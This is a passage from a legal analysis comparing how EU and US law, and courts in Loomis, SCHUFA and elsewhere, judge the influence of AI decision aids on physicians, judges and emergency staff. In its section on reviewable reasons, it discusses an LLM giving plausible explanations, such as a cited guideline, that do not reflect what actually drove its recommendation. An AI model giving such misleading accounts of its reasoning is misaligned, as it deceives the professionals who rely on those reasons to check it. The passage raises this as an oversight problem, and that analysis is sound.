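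The MDR and the AI Act both depend on the provider's stated purpose. Software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. A general chatbot may give a physician the same list of diagnoses as a diagnostic tool for the same symptoms, but it is not a medical device if the company doesn't offer it for medical use, and Annex III would not make it high-risk either. For diagnostic tools, EU law therefore distinguishes mainly between medical and general-purpose products, with little regard to how much either one influences physicians.

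For AI that is a component of a device, such as software that steers a surgical robot, the provider's purpose matters less. A component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function, or if its failure would endanger property or people's health or safety. In the second case, the European Commission looks at the "degree of influence" the AI has over a hazard, and counts false positives and false negatives as possible failures. One of its examples is software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy isn't a safety function, but the software is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide.

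The AI Act already contains a test based on the consequences of an error as well as the intended task. If the same approach applied to court tools, the provider of a tool that builds evidence timelines would have to consider how an incorrect timeline could affect a ruling, even if the provider only meant the tool to organise the file.

### Proposals to change the device rules

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the MDR and its sister regulation on diagnostic tests. The proposal would also move both laws from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in Section A products. For Section B products, only Article 6(1) and a few other provisions apply, according to the European Commission. After the move, an AI diagnostic tool could still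 be "high-risk" without having to meet those requirements directly. The Commission would instead update the requirements in device law, taking the AI Act into account, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*.

The proposal would also change Rule 11. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a Commission official said the aim was to match software classes more closely to clinical risk and avoid putting software in a higher class when its impact on patients is limited. The new rule would follow a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. It combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the significance of the software's information. That information may be used to treat or diagnose, to "drive" clinical management, or only to "inform" it.

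This would bring device law closer to a test of influence, because software that informs a decision could be in a lower class than software that drives it. The distinction would still depend on the role the manufacturer intends for the output, and physicians may not respond as intended. A tool that moved down to class I would generally no longer need a notified body, in which case it would also stop being high-risk under Article 6(1).

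The European Parliament voted for the first change, moving medical devices to Section B, on 26 March 2026, during negotiations over the law that delayed the high-risk rules, according to Medical Device Network. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted the AI Act and the device rules to apply in parallel, and the industry association MedTech Europe reported that the Council's position prevailed. MedTech Europe now sees the MDR revision as the main way to get the change.

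The Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies with a commercial interest in more inspections, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, so the existing Rule 11 still applies and devices remain in Section A.

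### Emergency calls and triage

The exemption matters for some health tools in emergency care. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritises police, firefighters or medical aid, or triages emergency patients. A triage tool that is a medical device and meets the conditions of Article 6(1) is high-risk on that ground and cannot be exempt. The European Commission's example of a high-risk tool under point 5(d) is therefore one that prioritises patients in an emergency department without clinical assessment or diagnosis. Few triage tools may fit this description, since deciding who is most urgent usually takes some clinical assessment.

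Another high-risk example is an assistant that transcribes emergency calls as they happen, compares them with past calls and alerts the call-taker to signs that someone's life is in danger. The Commission classifies it as high-risk because it helps the call-taker judge how severe the situation is. A different tool transcribes calls when the line is poor or the caller is panicking, and picks out relevant keywords. The Commission acknowledges that this helps the call-taker evaluate the call, but puts the tool outside point 5(d) because it doesn't evaluate or classify the call itself.

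Suppose a woman calls to say that her husband has collapsed and is not breathing. The assistant warns of a possible cardiac arrest, while the transcriber highlights "collapsed" and "not breathing". A trained call-taker would probably send an ambulance just as quickly with either tool. An error by the transcriber could even be more dangerous. The transcriber is meant to save the time spent asking callers to repeat themselves, so if it writes "now breathing", a call-taker who couldn't make out the words may have nothing to check it against. If the assistant fails to give a warning, the call-taker can at least compare that with what she has heard.

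The Commission also describes a display for the commander at an emergency site. It combines data from responders, drones and sensors to show where casualties are, along with details such as their body temperatures. The display falls within point 5(d) because of its link to triage, but it is exempt because it presents existing facts in a structured way without evaluating them. Marking the coldest casualties in red would presumably count as evaluation. Yet a commander who sees a list of temperatures is likely to look for the lowest anyway. The choice to show temperature rather than breathing rate may affect who gets help first more than the colour would.

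A recommendation matters more in the wildfire examples. One tool interprets weather risk data before a probable emergency to help decide where to place firefighters and equipment. It is exempt as preparatory, and the Commission mentions that analysts and the commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities. A second tool predicts how a fire will spread and clearly recommends how to allocate staff. It is high-risk even though it also supports people without replacing them, so human confirmation can't be what separates the two. The second tool gives its users a plan, and a commander under time pressure is more likely to adopt a plan than to work one out from a risk map.

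### How the Commission might answer the borderline cases

The European Commission would probably point first to its narrow reading of the exemption. If the provider of an exempt case-law database adds a feature that ranks precedents by how well they fit the judge's file, it can't keep the exemption by calling the feature "search". A casualty display that starts to suggest priorities would also lose its exemption.

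But the narrow reading applies to exemptions, and some of the most debatable tools don't need one. The evidence timeline, the hearing transcript and the emergency transcriber are outside Annex III, so their providers don't have to document a self-assessment or register the tool. The provider of the tool that checks finished judgments has to do both. An authority searching the EU database for misclassified tools would therefore find the judgment checker but not the timeline.

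Closeness to the decision is a better answer in many cases. It explains why a recommendation on admissibility is high-risk while a label for the type of claim is exempt, and why planning for a possible wildfire is treated more leniently than directing crews to a real one. It doesn't explain why the judgment checker is exempt, since a judge uses it after writing her decision, perhaps minutes before signing it, and hardly any tool comes closer to the ruling. The Commission exempts the checker because the judge has finished her own work first, so the deciding factor there is the order in which the person and the tool work.

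Under the EU test, linked tools count as one system. The Commission applies this rule to a system for courts with many similar cases, which extracts and groups the facts of each claim, searches earlier decisions for similar cases and patterns of reasoning, and drafts suggested text for the ruling. Extracting and grouping the facts could be exempt on its own, but the whole system is high-risk. The same would apply to an evidence timeline that feeds a drafting tool, or to an emergency transcription tool that passes keywords to a program that rates severity.

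This works when a provider sells the functions as one system, or when someone else connects them. It doesn't help if a judge takes a timeline from one company, finds precedents in another's database and relies on both when writing her ruling. The two outputs together may influence her as much as an integrated system would, but she combined them herself, and each company can still classify its own tool separately.

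## The view that a reviewable recommendation is only advice

A tool that recommends an outcome can't use the EU exemption for preparatory tasks, because the European Commission considers a recommendation too close to the decision. US law is more permissive about medical software. Software that makes recommendations to a physician can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device if she can review the basis for them and the developer doesn't intend her to rely primarily on them. The developer then doesn't need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

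Congress created this exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o) to the main federal statute on drugs and devices. The exclusion rests on the idea that a recommendation with visible reasons is advice, and that a person who weighs advice still makes the decision.

### The four criteria

Under section 520(o)(1)(E), a decision support function is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria, which the FDA interprets in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

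1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
2. The developer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or general, such as clinical guidelines.
3. The developer intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
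4. The developer intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The first two criteria concern a tool's inputs. Software that analyzes a CT scan is a device, even if it clearly explains the basis for its output, but software that analyzes the radiologist's written report of the scan may not be. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. These distinctions have little to do with influence, since a diagnosis based on the written report could sway a physician as much as one based on the scan.

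The third criterion excludes software for patients and their caregivers, and limits what software may tell a professional. The FDA accepts software meant to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision, but not software meant to replace or direct the professional's judgement. A ranked list of arthritis treatments is acceptable, while a specific diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a directive. The EU test differs sharply, because the European Commission treats ranking as a reason to deny an exemption.

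Even when a function meets all four criteria, the health secretary can bring it back under the device rules, after notice and public comment, by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the physician must be able to review

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the tool's intended use, including which professionals should use it and for which patients. It also recommends that they list the medical information the tool needs and explain how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.

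The developer should then describe in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm. The physician needs to know the general method, such as an expert panel or machine learning, and enough about the data to judge whether they represent her patients. She also needs the results of validation studies, including any patient groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable. The output should include any limits in the particular case, such as a missing test result. Developers may take another approach if it also makes independent review possible.

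Two of the FDA's examples show how disclosure can determine whether a tool is a device. One tool ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using outcomes from a database of clinical studies. It gives the oncologist the full study reports, the basis for the ranking and the studies that best match her patient, so it meets the fourth criterion. Another tool ranks depression treatments using the same kind of database, but it is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies. The FDA's classification doesn't depend on how often the oncologist or psychiatrist follows the tool's first suggestion.

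A tool must explain its recommendation for a physician to review it, however large its training set. The FDA describes a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Its recommendation isn't reviewable because the physician can't tell exactly which information the tool used, whether the developer kept the validation data separate from the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

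The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the fourth criterion. It doesn't ask them to measure the switch rate, or how often physicians notice that a recommendation is wrong.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, was stricter in several respects. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare it with the revision criterion by criterion. The main changes were:

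| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Medical information | What professionals normally discuss in a clinical conversation | Also other information, if accepted sources support its relevance |
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria |
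| A risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | Sometimes covered by the same non-enforcement policy |
| Automation bias and urgency | Considered under criterion 3 | Considered under criterion 4 |
| Explaining the algorithm | Detailed description of logic, data and validation | Summary of the approach, at a level that suits the user |

Critics cited in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) said the old rule on single recommendations forced developers to build "artificial choice" into their tools even when guidelines clearly favoured one treatment. The FDA now uses enforcement discretion, meaning it still regards such a tool as a device but doesn't intend to apply the device requirements. It could withdraw this policy without a change in the statute. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA hasn't explained how a developer should establish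 that only one option is clinically appropriate.

The new examples show how narrow the policy is. It covers a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But the FDA will regulate the tool if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or adds genetic data with no established relevance. The policy also covers software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a specific diagnosis for her to review, as long as it doesn't analyse the image itself.

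In February 2023 an industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance. It wanted the agency to allow single recommendations and to accept that urgency does not automatically make a tool a device, as Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in “Trade Group Pushes Back”* describes. The FDA refused in January 2025. A year later it gave developers much of what they wanted on single recommendations, but probably very little on urgency.

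The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, then reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The 29 January date appears in the header of a transcript of the FDA document and in MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Clinical Decision Support CDS Guide*, but the FDA's own page gives only "January 2026". The correction deleted a reference to time-critical decisions, probably the leftover wording under criterion 3 that the law firm Polsinelli had called a possible oversight in the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

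### Can a tool for urgent decisions qualify?

Law firms disagree about what the FDA achieved by moving automation bias and urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) treats their removal from the third as letting software do more without becoming a device, but doesn't mention that they reappear under the fourth. *Stranger Things*, on Epstein Becker Green's Health Law Advisor blog, also lists the removal among the changes that loosen the rules. A lawyer at that firm filed the 2023 petition.

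Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* is more cautious. The firm thinks the move may mean that urgency no longer matters under criterion 3, but notes that the FDA's examples suggest otherwise. Neither Covington nor Gonzalez and Newberger see a practical change, and nor does the consultancy Hardian Health in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. A tool has to meet all four criteria, so it makes little difference which one it fails.

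The guidance mostly supports this last reading. The FDA says it does not consider software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet criterion 4, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis. It also argues that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. A later passage is less strict. It lists urgency only as something the FDA "considers", so a developer might argue that a fairly urgent decision still leaves enough time. But the FDA gives no example of a time-critical tool that qualifies.

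It also doesn't define "time-critical", and its examples are hard to reconcile. It classes a tool that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care as time-critical. But a tool that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several intravenous fluids is not a device if it meets criterion 4. It isn't obvious that a physician using the second tool has more time to think than one using the first.

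Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that physicians routinely make urgent decisions, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 aeronautics paper. The aeronautics paper's age doesn't make the concern wrong, since people with less time can check less. But that one paper can't show how long a physician needs to review a recommendation, which a developer near the boundary has to know.

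### One tool in a clinic and an emergency department

Suppose a tool compares patients' records with a guideline on back pain and recommends one treatment. A woman visits a clinic after six months of lower back pain. Based on her history and examination findings, the tool recommends physiotherapy instead of referral to a surgeon.

The tool meets criterion 1 if it uses the radiologist's written report and not the scan. It meets criterion 2 because her history and the guideline are medical information. It fails criterion 3 because it names a single treatment, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if physiotherapy is the only clinically appropriate option. If the guideline supports a second treatment equally well, the developer has to include it or accept regulation.

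Under criterion 4, the physician should be able to see the guideline, its date and how the patient's details match its conditions. She might then notice that the record doesn't mention the numbness the patient described a few minutes earlier. The tool is still legally a device, but the FDA does not enforce device requirements against it. The agency takes the same approach to one of its examples, a tool that chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain.

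Suppose the developer also sells the tool to emergency departments. A man arrives after falling from a roof, with severe back pain and weakness in his legs, and the tool recommends immediate surgery. It uses the same kinds of information and gives the same explanation, but it fails criterion 4 because the physician is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. The policy on single recommendations no longer covers the tool either, because it requires the tool to meet the other criteria. Listing a second treatment wouldn't help, because the time problem would remain.

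All four criteria refer to what the developer intends. If the developer sells the tool only for chronic pain and an emergency physician uses it anyway, its legal status probably stays the same, though she has no extra time to check its reasoning.

### The comparison with guidelines and colleagues

The strongest argument for the American approach is that physicians already rely on advice they didn't work out for themselves. When a guideline or a colleague recommends a drug, nobody concludes that the guideline committee or the colleague made the decision. Software that finds the relevant page of the guideline and shows how the patient fits it may be easier to check than a colleague's opinion. The CDS Coalition argued that Congress meant to exclude this kind of transparent product, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in “Industry Group Petitions FDA”*. Law professor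 Barbara Evans went further in her own petition, arguing that the 2022 guidance infringed physicians' freedom of speech, as reported in Medtech Insight's *CDS Final Guidance Infringes On Free Speech, Professor Says*.

Strict rules can also make tools less useful. According to the National Law Review, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and others worried that developers would limit their products' capabilities to avoid regulation. There was also little evidence that the old preference for lists protected independent judgement, since lists of options swayed physicians in the sepsis experiment too.

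The comparison with a colleague has limits. A colleague's mistake affects the patients she is asked about, while a faulty program can give the same wrong advice in hundreds of hospitals. If the program isn't a device, the FDA doesn't check its accuracy before sale, which leaves much of the checking to the physicians who use it. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, still warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

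### Reasons that go unread or don't explain the answer

The main objection to the fourth criterion is that a physician may be able to review the basis for a recommendation and never do so. In its chemotherapy example, the FDA expects the oncologist to have enough time and training to assess the clinical studies. But if her waiting room is full, she may read only the name of the first drug. The tool would still meet the criterion, even if she relied on it as much as an emergency physician who had no time to review its basis.

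Defenders can reply that the same is true of guidelines, which physicians often follow without reading the underlying trials. The law can require a developer to provide reasons, but it can't hold the developer responsible for whether a physician reads them. This is a good defence of the rule as a way to divide responsibility between developers and physicians, but a weaker one of the claim that the recommendation is only advice, because that depends on what physicians do. The FDA itself excludes tools for urgent decisions because it predicts that physicians won't have time to review the reasons, and a rushed clinic appointment may leave too little time as well.

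An LLM can produce an explanation the same way it produces an answer, by generating plausible text, so its stated reasons may not be what led to the answer. Suppose an LLM recommends a drug because the drug's name appeared often in its training data, but cites a guideline as the reason. The physician could check the guideline carefully and still learn nothing about why the LLM recommended that drug.

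It may not matter if an LLM's justification was produced after the recommendation, provided the guideline it cites is real, applies to the patient and clearly supports the drug. A colleague might also recommend a drug from habit and find the justification afterwards, and the advice would still be good if the justification was sound. The physician needs sound reasons for the treatment and can check them without knowing how the LLM works.

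That reply is less convincing when the recommendation depends on weighing many facts, as in a ranking or a risk score. The physician needs to know which facts the tool used and how much weight it gave each, and an invented explanation could hide that it ignored her patient's kidney disease. The mammogram tool failed partly because physicians couldn't see which variables mattered most. If an LLM names the wrong variables, physicians still won't know which ones mattered, and they may be more confident in the recommendation.

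The FDA hasn't said how LLMs can meet the fourth criterion. Danzis and Dworkin note that the guidance suits rule-based software better than AI that finds complex patterns or uses proprietary data. Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance* concludes that "black box" models will struggle to qualify without features that allow independent assessment. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none with generative AI. A lawyer quoted in the same article said most generative tools were "dancing around" the regulated area, for example by handling administrative work or following established guidelines.

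On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which it says is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a tool directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could cause. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA might then treat some measurement and signal-processing functions as riskier, even when they don't tell anyone what to do, because users often can't verify the basis for the output. Reviewability would then affect how strictly the FDA treats a device, as well as whether a tool counts as a device.

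Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which generative tools are devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to apply the section 520(o) exclusions before it assesses risk. An LLM that met the four criteria would then never reach the risk assessment, so it would matter a great deal whether the FDA accepted a plausible explanation as the basis for a recommendation or required evidence that the explanation was true.

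## The view that whoever has the final say makes the decision

The American exclusion for medical software depends partly on whether a physician can check the reasons for a recommendation. Courts often take a simpler view of their own work. They treat a tool as merely assisting a judge if she may depart from it, gives her own reasons and is responsible for the result. She doesn't have to understand how the tool works, and nobody has to measure how much it influenced her. People often think about medicine the same way and regard the physician who signs an order as the one who made the decision.

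A serious argument for this view is that judges have always taken advice from people who don't make the decision. Probation officers recommend sentences, prosecutors ask for bail, and experts give opinions on how dangerous someone is. The law requires the judge to state her reasons and lets the defendant appeal if they are bad, without trying to measure how much each adviser swayed her. If a risk score is one more piece of advice, the same treatment should be enough. Leaving the final say with a judge also gives the defendant someone who can listen when he explains that an arrest on his record was a mistake.

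However, a judge can be responsible for a sentence that a score influenced. A law that makes the judge answerable for the sentence cannot settle whether the score changed it.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on the subject is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. In a plea deal, he pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

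The judge ordered a background report, which included scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment instrument made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: pretrial risk, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis was rated high risk on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still told the judge that the scores were factors in determining the right sentence.

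At the hearing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as being "at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of the score had violated his right to due process in three ways. He couldn't check its accuracy, because Northpointe treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The score described how groups of similar people behave, so he argued that it denied him an individual sentence. COMPAS also took his sex into account. A defence expert testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin,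 New York or California.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments without dissent. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the score, and could argue that the score was wrong. Using group data might have violated his rights if the score had decided the sentence, the court said, but the score was one factor among several and gave the judge fuller information about him. The court also found that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

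The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. She may use it in deciding whether he can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the "determinative factor". She must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any background report that includes a COMPAS score must warn her that:

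- Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
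- Its developers intended it for decisions by the Department of Corrections on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings may help a judge decide how much weight the score deserves, but they don't help her tell how much it influenced her decision.

The permitted use is also very close to a forbidden one. If a judge concludes, partly from the score, that a man can't live safely in the community, she will usually send him to prison. The judge in Loomis's case reasoned much like this when he ruled out probation. The score may contribute to such a conclusion but may not be "determinative", so a great deal depends on what that word means.

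Two justices wrote separately about this problem. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack distinguished between considering a score, which means weighing it with other factors, and relying on it, which means depending on it. She thought reliance would violate due process, and worried that her colleagues had used the two words interchangeably. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She reported that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court "needed all the help it could get", she wrote, yet it had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. The Court asked for the federal government's opinion, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* page records, and declined to hear the case in June 2017.

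### Can a judge know that the score was not determinative?

The main evidence that the score had not determined Loomis's sentence came from the judge who imposed it. At a later hearing, he said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, which he had used to corroborate his other findings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight".

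The judge may well have been right. Loomis had a long record, and his lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Risk scores have also had modest average effects on rulings, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. But the judge had seen the score before he sentenced Loomis, and he couldn't redo the decision without knowing it. He also had a reason to defend his ruling, because it was being challenged.

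The duty to explain other factors doesn't solve this problem, because a factor can support a sentence without having produced it. The maximum was seventeen and a half years, so the same crimes and record could probably have justified either eight years or eleven. If a score moves a judge from eight to eleven, he can still truthfully cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record to justify eleven, and an appeal court will find nothing missing. His explanation shows that the sentence would have been lawful without the score, but not that it would have been the same.

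COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered, so when he found that the score "reinforced" his view, he was partly counting the same arrests twice. A judge who treats such a score as independent corroboration will be more confident than the evidence justifies. That extra confidence may change nothing in a clear case, but in a borderline case it could be enough to turn probation into prison, and the judge might still remember the score as having confirmed what he already thought.

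Override rates are a partial check on how much a risk score influences a judge. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections predicted that its staff would disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because some circumstances fall outside what the tool measures. If a judge never departed from the score in hundreds of cases, there would be reason to suspect deference. But the expected override rate wouldn't rule it out, since how often a judge agrees with the score is little evidence of how much the score influenced the decisions.

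She could produce better evidence by writing down a provisional sentence before she looked at the score. Any change would then be visible, and she would have to explain it. The Wisconsin court didn't require this.

A defender of the court can reply that judges have never needed this kind of self-knowledge. Nobody can say whether a victim's tearful statement added a year to a sentence, and appeal courts only check that the stated reasons are lawful and sufficient. This is a good reply for deciding who is responsible, but a weaker defence of the rule in Loomis, because the court made the defendant's rights depend on the score's actual role in the judge's thinking. In Wisconsin, a defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and he will rarely have such evidence if the judge sincerely denies the claim.

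### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

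The word "solely" in Article 22 GDPR seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The barristers' chambers Cloisters, in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, calls the word a long-standing concern. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) pointed out that many risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions, because the person involved may simply "rubber stamp" them.

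The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, greatly narrowed that loophole. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held about her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret, as Northpointe had done with COMPAS. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to court.

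SCHUFA's argument is the simplest form of the final-say view, and the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected it. The court gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes calculating a score. Because SCHUFA's calculation was automated, the judges didn't need to examine what the bank's staff did with the result. The score also affected people significantly, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that received a low score refused the loan in "almost all cases". The judges concluded that when a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

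The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank couldn't explain it either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The AI Act also uses the word "preparatory" in its exemption for such tasks, but a company can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR just by describing its score as preparation.

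The evidence in the case was weaker than the conclusion may suggest. Banks refused almost everyone with a low score, which shows that their decisions agreed with the score when it was low, but doesn't show how much the score changed them. The judges took the German court's findings as given and didn't ask how many applicants would have got a loan without the score. They also didn't say how strongly a lender must draw on a score before Article 22 applies, so it is unclear whether the article covers a bank that follows low scores in, say, 60% of cases. A commentary on the legal website Mondaq also raises the question of what drawing strongly on a score means in practice.

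Even in Europe, Article 22 would not have covered Loomis's sentence, because a separate EU directive governs data used in criminal justice. That directive has a similar rule on automated decisions. But the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that a court could examine such a case by looking at how often judges imprison people with high scores, instead of relying on one judge's account of one sentence. That evidence would cover many cases, but it would again show only that judges' decisions agreed with the scores.

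Suppose an outside company scores emergency patients for their risk of a heart attack, and a hospital sends home almost everyone with a low score. The company's calculation could count as an automated decision even though a physician signs every discharge. The argument would be weaker if the hospital had built the tool itself, because it could then explain the score to its patients. The gap that worried the court arises when one organisation calculates the score and another acts on it.

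### Four tests of human control

The United Kingdom kept the word "solely" after leaving the EU, and Parliament defined it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling was used to reach the decision. An employee who approves a list of results without reading it would presumably not be meaningfully involved.

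To compare these phrases with the AI Act's "materially influence", suppose a program marks 100 hospital referrals as "urgent" or "routine", and a physician has the final say on each. The table shows how the four tests would probably apply to three ways of working.

| Test | She signs the list unread | She reads each file but accepts nearly every "routine" mark | She decides first, then changes five decisions after seeing the marks |
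|---|---|---|---|
| Is the decision based "solely" on automated processing? (GDPR, ordinary reading) | Probably | No | No |
| Is "meaningful human involvement" missing? (UK) | Yes | Depends on how well she reviews the files | No |
| Does she "draw strongly" on the output? (SCHUFA) | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Does the output "materially influence" the outcome? (AI Act) | Yes | Unclear, since she might have agreed anyway | Yes, in five cases |

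"Solely" is the hardest of these tests to meet, and "materially influence" is probably the easiest. But the four don't form a single scale, because the GDPR's wording and the British definition concern what the person does, while "draws strongly" and "materially influence" concern what the output does. The physician in the middle column may be careful and well informed, and accept nearly every mark because the program is good. Her involvement would then be meaningful, but a court that followed the reasoning in SCHUFA could still find that she draws strongly on the program.

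The legal consequences also differ, which partly justifies the different thresholds. A decision that falls under Article 22 is unlawful unless an exception applies. If a tool materially influences decisions, its provider may lose an exemption and have to meet extra duties, but can still sell the tool. It makes sense to require stronger evidence of a tool's role before banning a practice than before regulating it.

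### Laws that reserve judgment to judges

Several countries have written the final-say view into rules for their courts. Under Italy's Law 132/2025, when courts use AI, only the judge may decide how to interpret and apply the law, assess facts and evidence, and rule on the case. Like the AI Act's recital on courts, the Italian law specifies who has authority but does not limit how closely a judge may follow a tool's suggestion.

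Brazil's National Council of Justice took a similar position in Resolution 615/2025. Judges may use generative tools as aids, but the tools may not decide cases autonomously, and judges remain fully responsible for their rulings. The resolution also bans some uses outright. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) gives the example of predicting reoffending from personality traits. That ban goes further than the final-say view because it applies even when the judge is free to ignore the prediction. Isabela Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who served on the council's working group on generative AI.

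Heavy workloads could severely test the Brazilian rule. Brazil has the highest rate of litigation in the world, according to Ferrari and colleagues, and its courts are building their own generative systems for core judicial work. Ferrari and colleagues also describe how judges can spend hours on files that differ in only a few details and then write almost identical judgments. A tool that drafts these judgments could save a lot of time. But a judge with hundreds of similar drafts to approve may not have time to find the one that is wrong, even with the power to change any of them.

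In ruling T-323/2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court applied the principle to an actual judgment. A judge in Cartagena had asked ChatGPT questions in a case about whether an autistic child's family should pay fees for his treatment, and had included the answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning, but found that this had not happened because the judge had consulted ChatGPT after reaching and justifying his decision. It also told the body that administers the courts to issue guidance on using AI.

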